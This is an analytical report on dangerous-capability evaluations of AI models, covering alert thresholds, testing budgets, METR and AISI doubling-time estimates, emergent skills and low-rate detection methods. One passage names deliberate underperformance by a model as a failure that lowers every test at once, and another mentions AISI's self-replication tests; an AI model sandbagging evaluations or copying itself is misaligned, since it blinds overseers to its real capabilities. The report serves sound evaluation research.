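Testing only at the dangerous threshold avoids that error but gives no warning that a skill is approaching it. Officials may take the lack of results as reassurance and spend less on testing, and they can't start responding until the skill has arrived. The threshold may also be too high, particularly if several moderate skills do more harm together than each would alone. If new tests suddenly show fast growth, nobody can tell whether the skill has sped up or the old tests were underestimating it.

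Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near today's level and tests of more severe dangers, but they don't calculate the best division. They also simulate competition between developers, in which spending on new tests falls as commercial pressure grows. Estimates improve at first, because early spending paid for tests before they were needed, but then fall far below the true level just past the threshold. In that situation, a record of accurate early estimates would be misleading.

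### The lag in months

The time steps in these examples have no fixed length. If one unit of danger stands for one doubling of the time horizon, the weak programme's lag of 1.5 steps is about 10.5 months when horizons double every seven months, and 5.4 months at the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues measured. Faster growth shortens the lag in months because the skill reaches levels that some test will detect sooner. But the lag still uses up 1.5 of the four doublings in the opening case, and the response takes as many months as before.

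The effect of the lag also depends on how often evaluations are run. Suppose again that the alert is set at one hour and the danger at sixteen, that rounds happen every six months and take two weeks to run, and that responding takes six months. Three rounds happen early enough for safeguards to be ready if the doubling time is seven months, but only one does if it is 3.6 months. If the skill passes one hour just after a round, the chance that testers notice in time is as follows.

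| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Strong programme, sensitivity 2 | 99% | 96% |
| Weak programme, sensitivity 0.5 | 72% | 57% |

Running the weak programme's tests every month raises its chance only from 57% to 62%, while better tests would raise it to 96%. Repeating a test provides no new information in this framework, so the extra rounds help only because the last useful round comes a month later. The advantage of better tests is probably smaller in practice, since repeated rounds also give testers time to improve their elicitation.

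The formula also treats misses as independent, which makes both programmes look safer than they are. Weak elicitation could lower the results of every test at once, as could deliberate underperformance by the model, which Bova and colleagues list as a barrier to good testing. If there were a 20% chance of such a shared failure, the strong programme would miss at least 20% of crossings, however many tests it had.

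False positives cause the opposite problem. When an estimate is based on the highest danger detected, a single false positive above the AI model's true level makes it too high. With 100 tests above that level and a 1% false-positive rate on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%. A real programme would have to confirm a surprising result before acting on it, which would add to the lag.

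### What happens when money runs short

The sensitivities in the 2024 paper are invented. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, replaced them with data from the METR study by Kwa and colleagues. He simulated a new AI model every three months from 2025 to 2030, with the horizon doubling roughly every seven months across models. Each simulated model has a logistic success curve like the one METR fits. The slopes in METR's data vary a good deal between models, so Bova gave every simulated model the average slope.

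He then estimated the cost of testing. For each model in the data, he regressed the logarithm of the cost of running a task on the logarithm of the time a human takes to do it. The cost roughly doubled when the task length doubled.

A full evaluation, as Bova defines it, covers tasks from those that the AI model completes 90% of the time to those that it completes 10% of the time, spread evenly over the doublings in between. Because cost rises in proportion to length, the total comes to

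$$C \propto t_{\max} - t_{\min}$$

where $t_{\max}$ and $t_{\min}$ are the lengths of the longest and shortest tasks. If the curve has a slope of 1, about what METR's first release implies for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, these lengths are nine times the horizon and one ninth of it. Almost all the money goes on the longest tasks.

When the budget falls short, the simulated testers drop the hardest tasks first. At a slope of 1, half the budget still covers tasks up to 4.6 times the horizon, and a tenth covers tasks up to the horizon. A tenth therefore leaves half the range of difficulty, but the AI model completes each remaining task at least half the time.

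Bova compared two ways of turning the results into an alert. The first uses METR's fitted 50% horizon, with a threshold of $2^{20}$ seconds. The second uses a weighted benchmark score, which adds up the success rates at each level of difficulty and gives harder levels more weight. Its threshold is 62.5, roughly what a model with a horizon of $2^{20}$ seconds would get in a full evaluation. Bova chose the score to represent developers' common practice of setting a threshold as a share of tasks solved.

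The fitted horizon worked well even after large budget cuts, with detections rising steeply at the right moment, but the weighted score needed close to the full budget. With less money, detection using the weighted score came late, and the share of runs with no detection by 2030 grew as the budget shrank.

The score falls behind because it leaves out what the AI model could do on the missing tasks. With fewer hard tasks in the set, a model needs a much longer horizon to reach the same score of 62.5. A rough reconstruction with a slope of 1 and no random noise gives a full-budget score of about 60 at the threshold, close to Bova's figure. In this reconstruction, half the budget delays detection by about one doubling, and a tenth of the budget delays it by nearly eight. These delays are 7 and 54 months at Bova's doubling time, or 3.6 and 28 months at the newer one. Most of the delay comes from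 comparing a score on one set of tasks with a threshold calculated for another, so a developer could avoid much of it by recalculating the threshold after every cut.

### How far to trust the fitted horizon

The fitted horizon did well in the simulation partly because Bova generated the results from logistic curves and then fitted logistic curves to them. Tasks with success rates between 50% and 90% were therefore enough to recover the right answer. Real results follow a logistic curve less closely. METR took its data for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was near the upper end of the task set, and changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changes could only improve the model's results. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and so raised the original estimate, and there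 were too few hard tasks to correct it.

A developer who drops the hardest tasks moves every evaluation towards that situation. In this example the error made the horizon look longer, which would cause an early alert and perhaps a false alarm. That is less dangerous than the delays from the weighted score, so Bova's preference for the fitted horizon still looks right. The same METR analysis also supports his fixed slope, because a single slope for all models predicted results on held-out tasks better than a separate slope for each.

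Bova describes his threshold of $2^{20}$ seconds as roughly two weeks, counting all 24 hours of each day. In METR's working hours, it is 291 hours, or about seven working weeks. A full evaluation at that level would need tasks that take a person up to about 2,600 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. Nobody is likely to build many of those, and METR already has too few tasks at much easier levels. The budget cuts in the simulation are therefore closer to the normal case than to a stress test.

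The older doubling time of seven months also affects the results. At that rate, horizons that start at one hour in early 2025 reach 291 hours in late 2029. If they double every 3.6 months, they get there in the second half of 2027. The cost of a full evaluation rises as fast as the horizon, about threefold a year at the slower rate and tenfold at the faster one. A fixed budget that covers a full evaluation today would cover a tenth of the cost after 23 months at the slower rate, or after 12 months at the faster one. Falling prices for computation would offset some of this increase. But the simulation counts only the cost of running the AI model. It leaves out the cost of paying skilled people to time themselves on the tasks, which also rises as the tasks get longer.

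### How often to test

Both of Bova's frameworks take the testing schedule as given. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, calculate the best interval between tests for a different problem, a company that checks whether an AI agent it has deployed still works. The agent's reliability drifts at random, and the company grows less certain about it until the next test. If $c$ is the cost of a test, $q$ the variance that drift adds each week and $\kappa$ the cost of each unit of uncertainty, the average weekly cost of testing every $h$ weeks is roughly $c/h + \kappa q h/2$. It is lowest at

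$$h^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\kappa q}}$$

The best interval between tests halves if drift is four times as fast, and doubles if a test costs four times as much. They also prove that testing has no value if its findings can't lead to a repair. The equivalent for dangerous skills is an alert that nobody can act on, such as one that comes when the usable warning is already far below zero.

A dangerous skill that keeps doubling moves in a known direction, so the formula needs changing. Suppose that the harm from late detection is proportional to the doublings that go unnoticed. A shorter doubling time $T$ then raises the cost of waiting twice over, since skills cross thresholds more often and each month of delay hides more growth. The average cost is $c/h + Ah/(2T^2)$, where $A$ measures how bad one unnoticed doubling is, and the best interval is

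$$h^* = T\sqrt{\frac{2c}{A}}$$

The interval between tests should therefore shrink in proportion to the doubling time. If six months was right when horizons doubled every seven months, about three months is right when they double every 3.6 months. This assumes that the cost of a test stays the same. If the cost rises tenfold in a year, as in the faster case above, the best interval under the formula becomes about three times longer, unless the harm from an unnoticed doubling also rises. That harm should rise as the skill approaches the dangerous threshold. A developer who counted only the cost of testing would test less and less often as the threshold got closer.

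Frequent tests also need consistent scoring. Zhang and Esposito studied 2,611 recorded job interviews conducted by an AI agent, which human reviewers scored between March and August 2026. Two reviewers of the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. The raw scores flattened when the stricter one joined, but after adjusting for who was scoring, the researchers found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations over the period. Neither of Bova's frameworks includes this kind of error. In a dangerous capability evaluation that relies on expert graders, a change of graders could hide real growth in the same way.

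## Measured doubling times and how far they can be trusted

Any warning time calculated from doublings depends on the estimated doubling time. METR has published a series of estimates for software tasks, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has done the same for hacking. Both now put growth at nearly twice the pace they first estimated.

### Software tasks

METR's estimates all use the same basic method but cover different models and tasks. The table shows how long the opening case's buffer of four doublings would last under each estimate.

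| METR's estimate | Models and tasks | Doubling time, months | Four doublings, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | 7 | 28 |
| January 2026 | since 2023, enlarged task set | 4.3 | 17.2 |
| January 2026 | since 2024, original tasks | 3.6 | 14.3 |
| January 2026 | since 2024, enlarged task set | 2.9 | 11.7 |
| November 2026 | public models, longer and harder tasks | 3.6 | 14.4 |

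Much of the difference comes from the starting date. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to METR's horizons and compared how well each predicted later results. The best predictor was two straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) and one for all other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by growth two to three times as fast. The seven-month figure therefore averages a slow period with the start of a fast one, and a developer who still plans with it assumes a pace that ended around 2024. Several curves in which growth keeps accelerating also predicted well, and if one of those is right, the doubling time will soon be shorter than 3.6 months.

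The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which alone takes 2.6 months off the lead time. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two figures describe growth in slightly different things. The estimate's return to 3.6 months (about 109 days) in November 2026 is not evidence of a slowdown, because METR had changed the tasks again.

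One of Epoch's four measures, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code, without outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not aimed their recent training at such conditions, but it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. If the training explanation is right, the doubling time of a dangerous skill depends on how closely the skill resembles what developers are training for, and hacking resembles it closely.

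### Cyber tasks

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. The length of cyber tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI estimated a doubling time of roughly eight months and called this an upper bound, meaning that growth might be faster.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the test. Models must find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained target systems, for example by attacking a website or working out how a program functions without its source code. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the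 units of text that a model reads and writes. A model's 80% horizon is the length of task, measured in expert time, that it is estimated to complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes.

Suppose a government had planned in November 2025 around a buffer of three doublings in cyber skill, expecting each to take eight months, for 24 months of lead time. Three months later, a revised estimate of the doubling time would have cut that lead time to about 14 months, with no change to the government's thresholds or response. After subtracting the 12.5 months of delays used in earlier examples, the usable warning falls from 11.5 months to 1.6.

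Leaving out any single model keeps the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but across that range the usable warning varies from slightly negative to 2.5 months. AISI also recalculated METR's software trend at 80% success for models since late 2024 and got 4.2 months, so estimates from the two institutes' different tasks agree fairly well.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed well above both of AISI's trend lines. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. An isolated break shortens the lead time once, by 4.7 months for each doubling above the line, while a faster trend also shortens every later doubling. The two look the same until several more models have appeared, so planners have to respond before they know which it is, and it is safer to assume the faster trend.

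AISI's results for Mythos Preview also improved between two checkpoints of the same model. A developer that tests each named model only once could miss such an improvement.

### Faster progress inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most direct evidence that growth is still speeding up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. Those staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before.

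The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With every developer's models included, the estimate is 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, to explain the difference.

If each point on the index corresponds to a fixed number of doublings, lead time shrinks by the same factor as the pace increases. A buffer that lasts 24 months at the earlier pace lasts 12.6 months at 1.9 times that pace, and between 8.6 and 16 months across the confidence interval. Across all the analysis choices, the range is 8 to 22 months, so a response that takes a year could be ready anywhere from 10 months early to four months late.

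Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to say where the redactions affected its conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so even the full data might not settle the matter.

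Including unreleased models changes the estimate considerably. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single step up at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. The internal models rule out that reading. METR's horizons for public models also show little change in pace, since 3.6 months is close to its earlier estimates. Outside testers who see only released models may therefore be using a doubling time that no longer holds inside the company.

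Whether the faster pace lasts depends on its cause. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much Anthropic's research labour would have to speed up to explain the faster pace. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so if better algorithms supply all the extra speed, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both research labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have sped up four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

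By this reasoning, AI tools have to keep increasing the speed-up of research labour just to hold the new pace. If they stopped adding to it, doubling times would lengthen again. If the tools improve faster than ideas run out, doubling times will keep shrinking, as in the earlier table, where each doubling took 10% less time than the last.

The same uncertainty affects an alert based on the pace of progress itself. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97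 from one of the private indicators. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it only plausible that the July models had crossed the early warning threshold, and agrees that catastrophic risk from them was low.

The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the published data can't show whether the company is above or below two. Setting the alert at 1.5 would have avoided much of this dispute, as would counting the alert as reached once the interval includes the threshold.

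### Too few hard tasks

Measurements are least reliable for the most capable models, which are closest to a dangerous threshold. METR (2026) noted in a progress report that its original tasks mostly took human contractors eight hours or less. Even the enlarged task set was unreliable above sixteen hours. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of growth at the current rate.

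AISI has the same problem with cyber tasks. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and also on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

Perfect scores on six tasks don't establish that a model meets the 80% success rate that AISI's horizon requires. A model that could solve only 61% of all cyber tasks of that length would still solve six randomly chosen ones about 5% of the time. More attempts at the same six tasks would hardly help, because attempts at one task tend to end the same way. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if each attempt were independent. The scores also don't set an upper limit, so the model's real horizon could be far longer than twelve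 hours.

AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it measures their horizons, because without the limit success rates are too high to calculate one. In its cyber ranges it allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that models would still improve with more. The limit makes models comparable over time but understates what they can do. It probably also understates how fast they improve, because AISI finds that recent models gain the most from more tokens. The true doubling time could therefore be shorter than 4.7 months.

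In May 2026 METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published horizon, and it warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. GPT-5.5 was one of the two models that broke AISI's cyber trend. Anyone who relied on METR's series would have seen any gains it made only as part of a larger jump at the next model tested.

Harder tasks are the obvious remedy, but they require a lot of skilled work. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than the 2,529 hours that METR's original study needed in total. METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks, but their lengths are estimates, according to Newsroom America. The longer tasks let the scale measure more capable models, but the estimated lengths make those measurements less certain.

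### What each error does to lead time

An error in the doubling time changes the lead time in proportion. An error in the measured level acts differently. If a model's true horizon is $f$ times the measured one, the remaining lead time is shorter by

$$T \log_2 f$$

however wide the buffer is. The table applies this to four doublings at 3.6 months each, a lead time of 14.4 months.

| Source of error | Size | Change in lead time |
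|---|---|---|
| Uncertain human task times, effect on the doubling time | under 10% | up to 1.4 months either way |
| Systematic error in human task times, effect on the level | factor of 2.3 | 4.3 months either way |
| Ignoring failed human attempts | true horizons 28–47% longer | 1.3 to 2 months shorter |
| METR's modelling mistake, since corrected | correction cut recent horizons by up to 20% | up to 1.2 months longer |

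ErnestScribbler estimated the sizes in the first three rows by reanalysing METR's data. METR's task lengths leave out people who failed the task. Those people would presumably have needed longer, so counting them raises both the estimated task lengths and the models' horizons. As before, errors in level mostly cancel if testers measure both thresholds on the same tasks.

The doubling time is therefore much more reliable than the horizon itself, unless METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test. Those people would have finished sooner than a typical professional, making the long tasks look shorter than they are. Recent models would then have longer horizons than METR reports, and because older models' horizons would not change, the true doubling time would be shorter.

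The mistake in the last row was in regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too extreme. METR corrected it in March 2026 and found that it had affected estimates for recent models more than those for older ones. It expects estimates to become more sensitive to analysis choices as models approach the top of the task set.

One doubling of task length may not represent as much progress as another. METR's method assumes that difficulty for AI rises by the same amount with each doubling. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's on all twelve measures they used. Difficulty changes little between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

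If the alert is set at 15 minutes and danger begins at 4 hours, four doublings separate them. The first requires almost no gain in ability, so the lead time is closer to 11 months than 14.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. They also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the scores almost exactly matched METR's horizons. The old and new curves also nearly coincide for the strongest models. The flat stretch is therefore a reason to avoid setting alerts at horizons of a few minutes, but it casts little doubt on the measured growth rate.

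The larger concern is tasks longer than about 30 hours. Difficulty might also level off there, or rise steeply, and no data yet show which. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours. If 30-hour and 120-hour tasks turned out to be equally hard for them, a planner who expected those two doublings to take seven months would lose that time without notice. A steep rise in difficulty would give planners more time, but they can't count on it.

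### Benchmarks and real work

METR's trend is influential. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Critics object that the tasks are too tidy to represent real work.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with OpenAI and Google data on how AI performs in their internal work. Naam converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the METR horizons they imply. At 80% success, the implied horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's for the same models. For the best model from any company in September 2026, the benchmark trend implies a horizon of nearly 27 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's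 internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted.

Other evidence supports this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee. METR itself found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when automatic checks are used. In its November update, models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

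Naam responds to three objections from critics. One is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure to convert from. This has some merit, because the conversion relies on METR horizons in the range where METR was running out of tasks. Another is that Anthropic may simply be far ahead of the other two companies. That could explain why the ratio rises from 33 to 133 when the comparison switches from OpenAI's own model to the best model anywhere, but it doesn't explain the original ratio of 33.

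The remaining reply is that some real tasks are impossible, and even a modest share of them could account for much of the gap. Suppose that 15% of a company's tasks are impossible for anyone, perhaps because the data doesn't exist. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, a model must then succeed at 94% of the possible ones. On a METR-style curve with a slope of 1, the 94% horizon is a quarter of the 80% horizon, so the measured horizon is four times too short. If 19% of tasks are impossible, it is twenty times too short, and at 20% there is no 80% horizon to measure. A fixed share of impossible tasks would not explain slower growth, since it shortens every model's horizon by the same factor, but the evidence for slower growth covers only four months at one company.

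How reassuring this is depends on the danger. A ratio of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate. If a dangerous skill requires the kind of work Naam describes, with unclear goals and a lot of background knowledge, models will reach it about that much later than the benchmark implies, and later still if real-work horizons do grow more slowly. Taking over most of a company's AI research probably requires this kind of work.

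Breaking into a network is closer to the benchmark tasks because the attacker can see whether an attempt has worked, can usually try again, and doesn't need the code to meet a colleague's standards. An attacker may also accept a success rate far below 80%. For cyber thresholds, a planner should use the benchmark's doubling time without adding the 18 months.

### Skills with no doubling time

Biology has no comparable series. AISI tests models on open-ended biology questions, on which people with doctorates or equivalent experience score 38%. In 2022 models scored about 40% below that baseline, and by 2025 about 60% above it. Models first wrote laboratory protocols that AISI's graders rated feasible in late 2024, and they now outperform experts by up to 90% at troubleshooting experiments. In a study of people without a scientific background, those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing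 a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those who used only the internet.

These results show fast progress but don't provide a lead time. The biology scores work out to roughly 23% in 2022 and 61% in 2025. Over that period, the odds of a right answer doubled about every 15 months, while the share of wrong answers took about three years to halve. Growth could be measured either way, and the data give no reason to prefer one. A buffer of three doublings would last just under four years if measured by the odds, and about nine if each halving of wrong answers counts as a doubling. Nobody has established what score corresponds to danger. AISI also found that models still struggled to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish, which a question-and-answer score would not reveal.

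Timing people on laboratory tasks might not solve this. A horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR found little connection between human time and AI difficulty for questions about videos, and people doing laboratory work spend much of their time waiting for cells to grow. AISI's tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, have a related limitation because they measure success rates. These rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025 and can't double again without exceeding 100%.

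For these skills, a developer has to choose particular results as alerts, such as the first feasible protocol or the first complete plasmid design, and rely on expert judgment to estimate the time between them. The 3.6-month figure can serve as a pessimistic assumption for work done on a computer, but no measurement supports using it for laboratory work.

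## Experiments on whether skills appear gradually and what tests miss

A buffer between the alert and the dangerous threshold helps only if a skill stays between the two long enough for a test to find it. Trends from METR and AISI suggest that skills do, but these trends average over many tasks, and a smooth average can include sudden jumps in individual skills. Since 2022, researchers have looked for such jumps directly, mostly by training small models and recording when each skill appears.

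### The argument about emergence

In 2022 Wei and colleagues catalogued 137 abilities that larger language models had and smaller ones lacked, which they called emergent. Performance on such a task stays near chance up to some model size and then rises steeply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding as examples. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) quotes Wei and colleagues' full definition, which adds that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend from smaller models. A dangerous skill of this kind could pass both the alert threshold and the dangerous threshold in the same model, leaving no lead time.

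Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring creates many of the jumps. If a test gives credit only for a fully correct answer, a steadily improving model scores close to zero until it gets nearly every part right, as in the earlier example of the 32-step attack. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they replotted the results with continuous measures, which give partial credit, and found mostly smooth curves. They accepted that some jumps could be real. In their own analysis, 8% of the most jump-like tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, still showed jumps.

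*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reported that continuous measures did not remove the jumps on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. It compared three scores for checkpoints of the same models: the share of right answers, the probability the model gives to the right answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in all the predicted probabilities. All three improved sharply once the training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, fell below a certain level.

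Training loss falls predictably as developers add compute, so a developer who knew the loss at which a skill appears could estimate when a model would reach it. But someone has to train a model past that loss to identify it, so the method gives later developers more warning than the leader. Berti and colleagues also note that the link between loss and skill can break down when a task differs from the training data, as a new kind of attack might.

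### Identical training runs with different skills

Training is expensive, so most plots of skill against size show a single training run for each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models, changing only the random seed between models of the same size. The seed fixes a model's starting values and the order of its training data. In one task, they trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters. Some models had learned a method that also worked on longer numbers, while others mostly failed.

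As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Some runs succeeded at sizes well below the jump, but a developer who trained one model per size would probably see only the jump and conclude that the larger size had made the skill possible. The runs still formed clusters of successes and failures when the researchers switched to a continuous measure of the worst error in each answer, so the scoring did not explain the clusters.

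The same split appeared in a language model trained on ordinary text. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values 80 times, and trained each resulting copy on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero. At 10%, one group stayed near zero and another reached at least 25%, the chance level. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around chance or better. A version three times the size did the same at 10%.

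The two groups differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer in the required format, so a score near zero may be a poor measure of what a model knows. Testers can often fix a format problem with better prompts or a little extra training.

Jumps can also happen within a single training run. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of small language models. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had already appeared once in the prompt. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned this. At smaller sizes, some runs never did, and the others learned it at widely different points in training.

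In the run the researchers plotted, the probability of the right answer stayed very small and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Late in training, neighbouring checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or 0.7% of the run. The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a model uses to predict the next one. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the checkpoint from before the jump, it recovered most of the missing performance.

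These results are strong evidence that a single narrow skill can appear with almost no notice, even on a continuous measure. They are weaker evidence about dangerous skills, because the largest of these models has 410 million parameters and each task is to predict one word or number. Breaking into a company's network takes many narrow skills. If those appear at different times, overall performance can rise fairly steadily, and testers will usually see most of them before a model can carry out the whole attack.

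Random variation between runs also limits what one test result can show. Suppose that 10% of training runs at some size acquire a skill. A developer who trains one pilot model has a 10% chance of seeing it, while one who trains ten has a 65% chance. Extra pilots give warning at sizes where the typical run still fails. The months of warning they add depend on how quickly the share of successful runs grows with size, which these experiments measured only for harmless tasks. A rival who follows the same recipe could also, by chance, train a model with a skill that the tested model lacks.

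Across large numbers of ordinary tasks, progress looks gradual. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, reports an MIT study of 3,000 work tasks, with 17,000 evaluations by people who do such work. The researchers found substantial evidence that AI improves across many tasks at once, which they call a "rising tide", and little evidence of "crashing waves", or abrupt gains on one set of tasks at a time.

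Yet in the same data, the time horizon, meaning the length of task that leading models complete half the time, rose from three or four hours to a week between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. Success falls only slowly as tasks get longer, so a small gain in the success rate lengthens the horizon a lot. A logistic curve through the figures Clark quotes puts success on a 3.5-hour task at about 64% at the end of the period, up from 50%, while the horizon grew roughly elevenfold. On such a flat curve, an error of five percentage points in the success rate shifts the horizon by about 1.3 doublings. For work of this kind, an alert based on success at fixed tasks would be more stable than one based on the horizon.

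### Finding a skill while the score is near zero

If a model fails all twenty attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%. Evaluators can use several methods to look for success rates this low, and each gives a different amount of extra warning.

The most direct method is to make many more attempts. In PassUntil, which Hu and colleagues proposed in 2023, testers sample answers until some pass, then estimate the success rate from the number of attempts. Five passes in 10,000 attempts give a rate of 0.05%, which would appear as zero on an ordinary benchmark. Using this method on small models, Hu and colleagues closely predicted how well a model with 2.4 billion parameters would write code before they trained it. Berti and colleagues list PassUntil among the methods for forecasting emergent abilities.

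The next table shows how much warning this could give on a task of fixed length, if the dangerous threshold is a 50% success rate and horizons double every 3.6 months. It lists the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success. The last two columns use METR's logistic curve with a slope of 1 and Ord's constant failure rate.

| Success rate to detect | Attempts | Lead time, logistic curve | Lead time, constant failure rate |
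|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 11 months | 6 months |
| 1% | 299 | 24 months | 10 months |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 36 months | 12 months |

Going from 29 attempts to 2,995 adds two years of lead time under one curve and less than six months under the other. Data on long tasks don't yet show which curve is more accurate at such low success rates, so a developer shouldn't plan on two extra years. Attempts also use a lot of compute. At AISI's cyber-range limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, 299 attempts would use about 30 billion tokens. Because attempts at the same task tend to end the same way, it is better to spread them over many tasks than to repeat one task thousands of times. If a skill appears as abruptly as those in the Pythia runs, extra attempts might find nothing before the jump.

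Fine-tuning, which is extra training on a chosen task, can make the jump happen at a smaller scale. Zhao and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Snell and colleagues found this by fine-tuning models on the task they wanted to forecast. Snell and colleagues varied the amount of fine-tuning data, measured how far the jump moved, and used the results to predict when the skill would appear in ordinary models trained with up to about four times as much compute. The Qwen experiment is consistent with this, since raising the share of MMLU questions had much the same effect as using a larger model.

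By the earlier conversion, a forecast that looks ahead to four times the compute gives about 15 months of warning if effective compute triples every year, and about seven if it grows tenfold every year. With the 12.5 months of delays from the earlier examples, safeguards would be ready nearly three months early in the slower case and five months late in the faster one. Fourfold was the best result, so a typical forecast would give less warning. To forecast a dangerous skill this way, the developer also has to collect examples of the dangerous work and train a model to do it. Harmless substitute tasks avoid this, but someone must then show that the substitute and the real skill appear at the same scale.

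Jones and colleagues (2025) forecast behaviour so rare that a test of normal size may never produce it. Each prompt has some probability, usually tiny, of drawing out the behaviour. They measured these probabilities for a sample of prompts, looked at how the highest ones grew as the sample got larger, and extrapolated to larger numbers of prompts. Their forecasts held for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

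A developer who tests 10,000 prompts could forecast the worst case among 10 million. If users send a million prompts a day, the service reaches that number in ten days, but the developer has the forecast before release, when it can still add safeguards or hold the model back. The forecast applies to wider use of an existing model and does not predict the skill of the next one.

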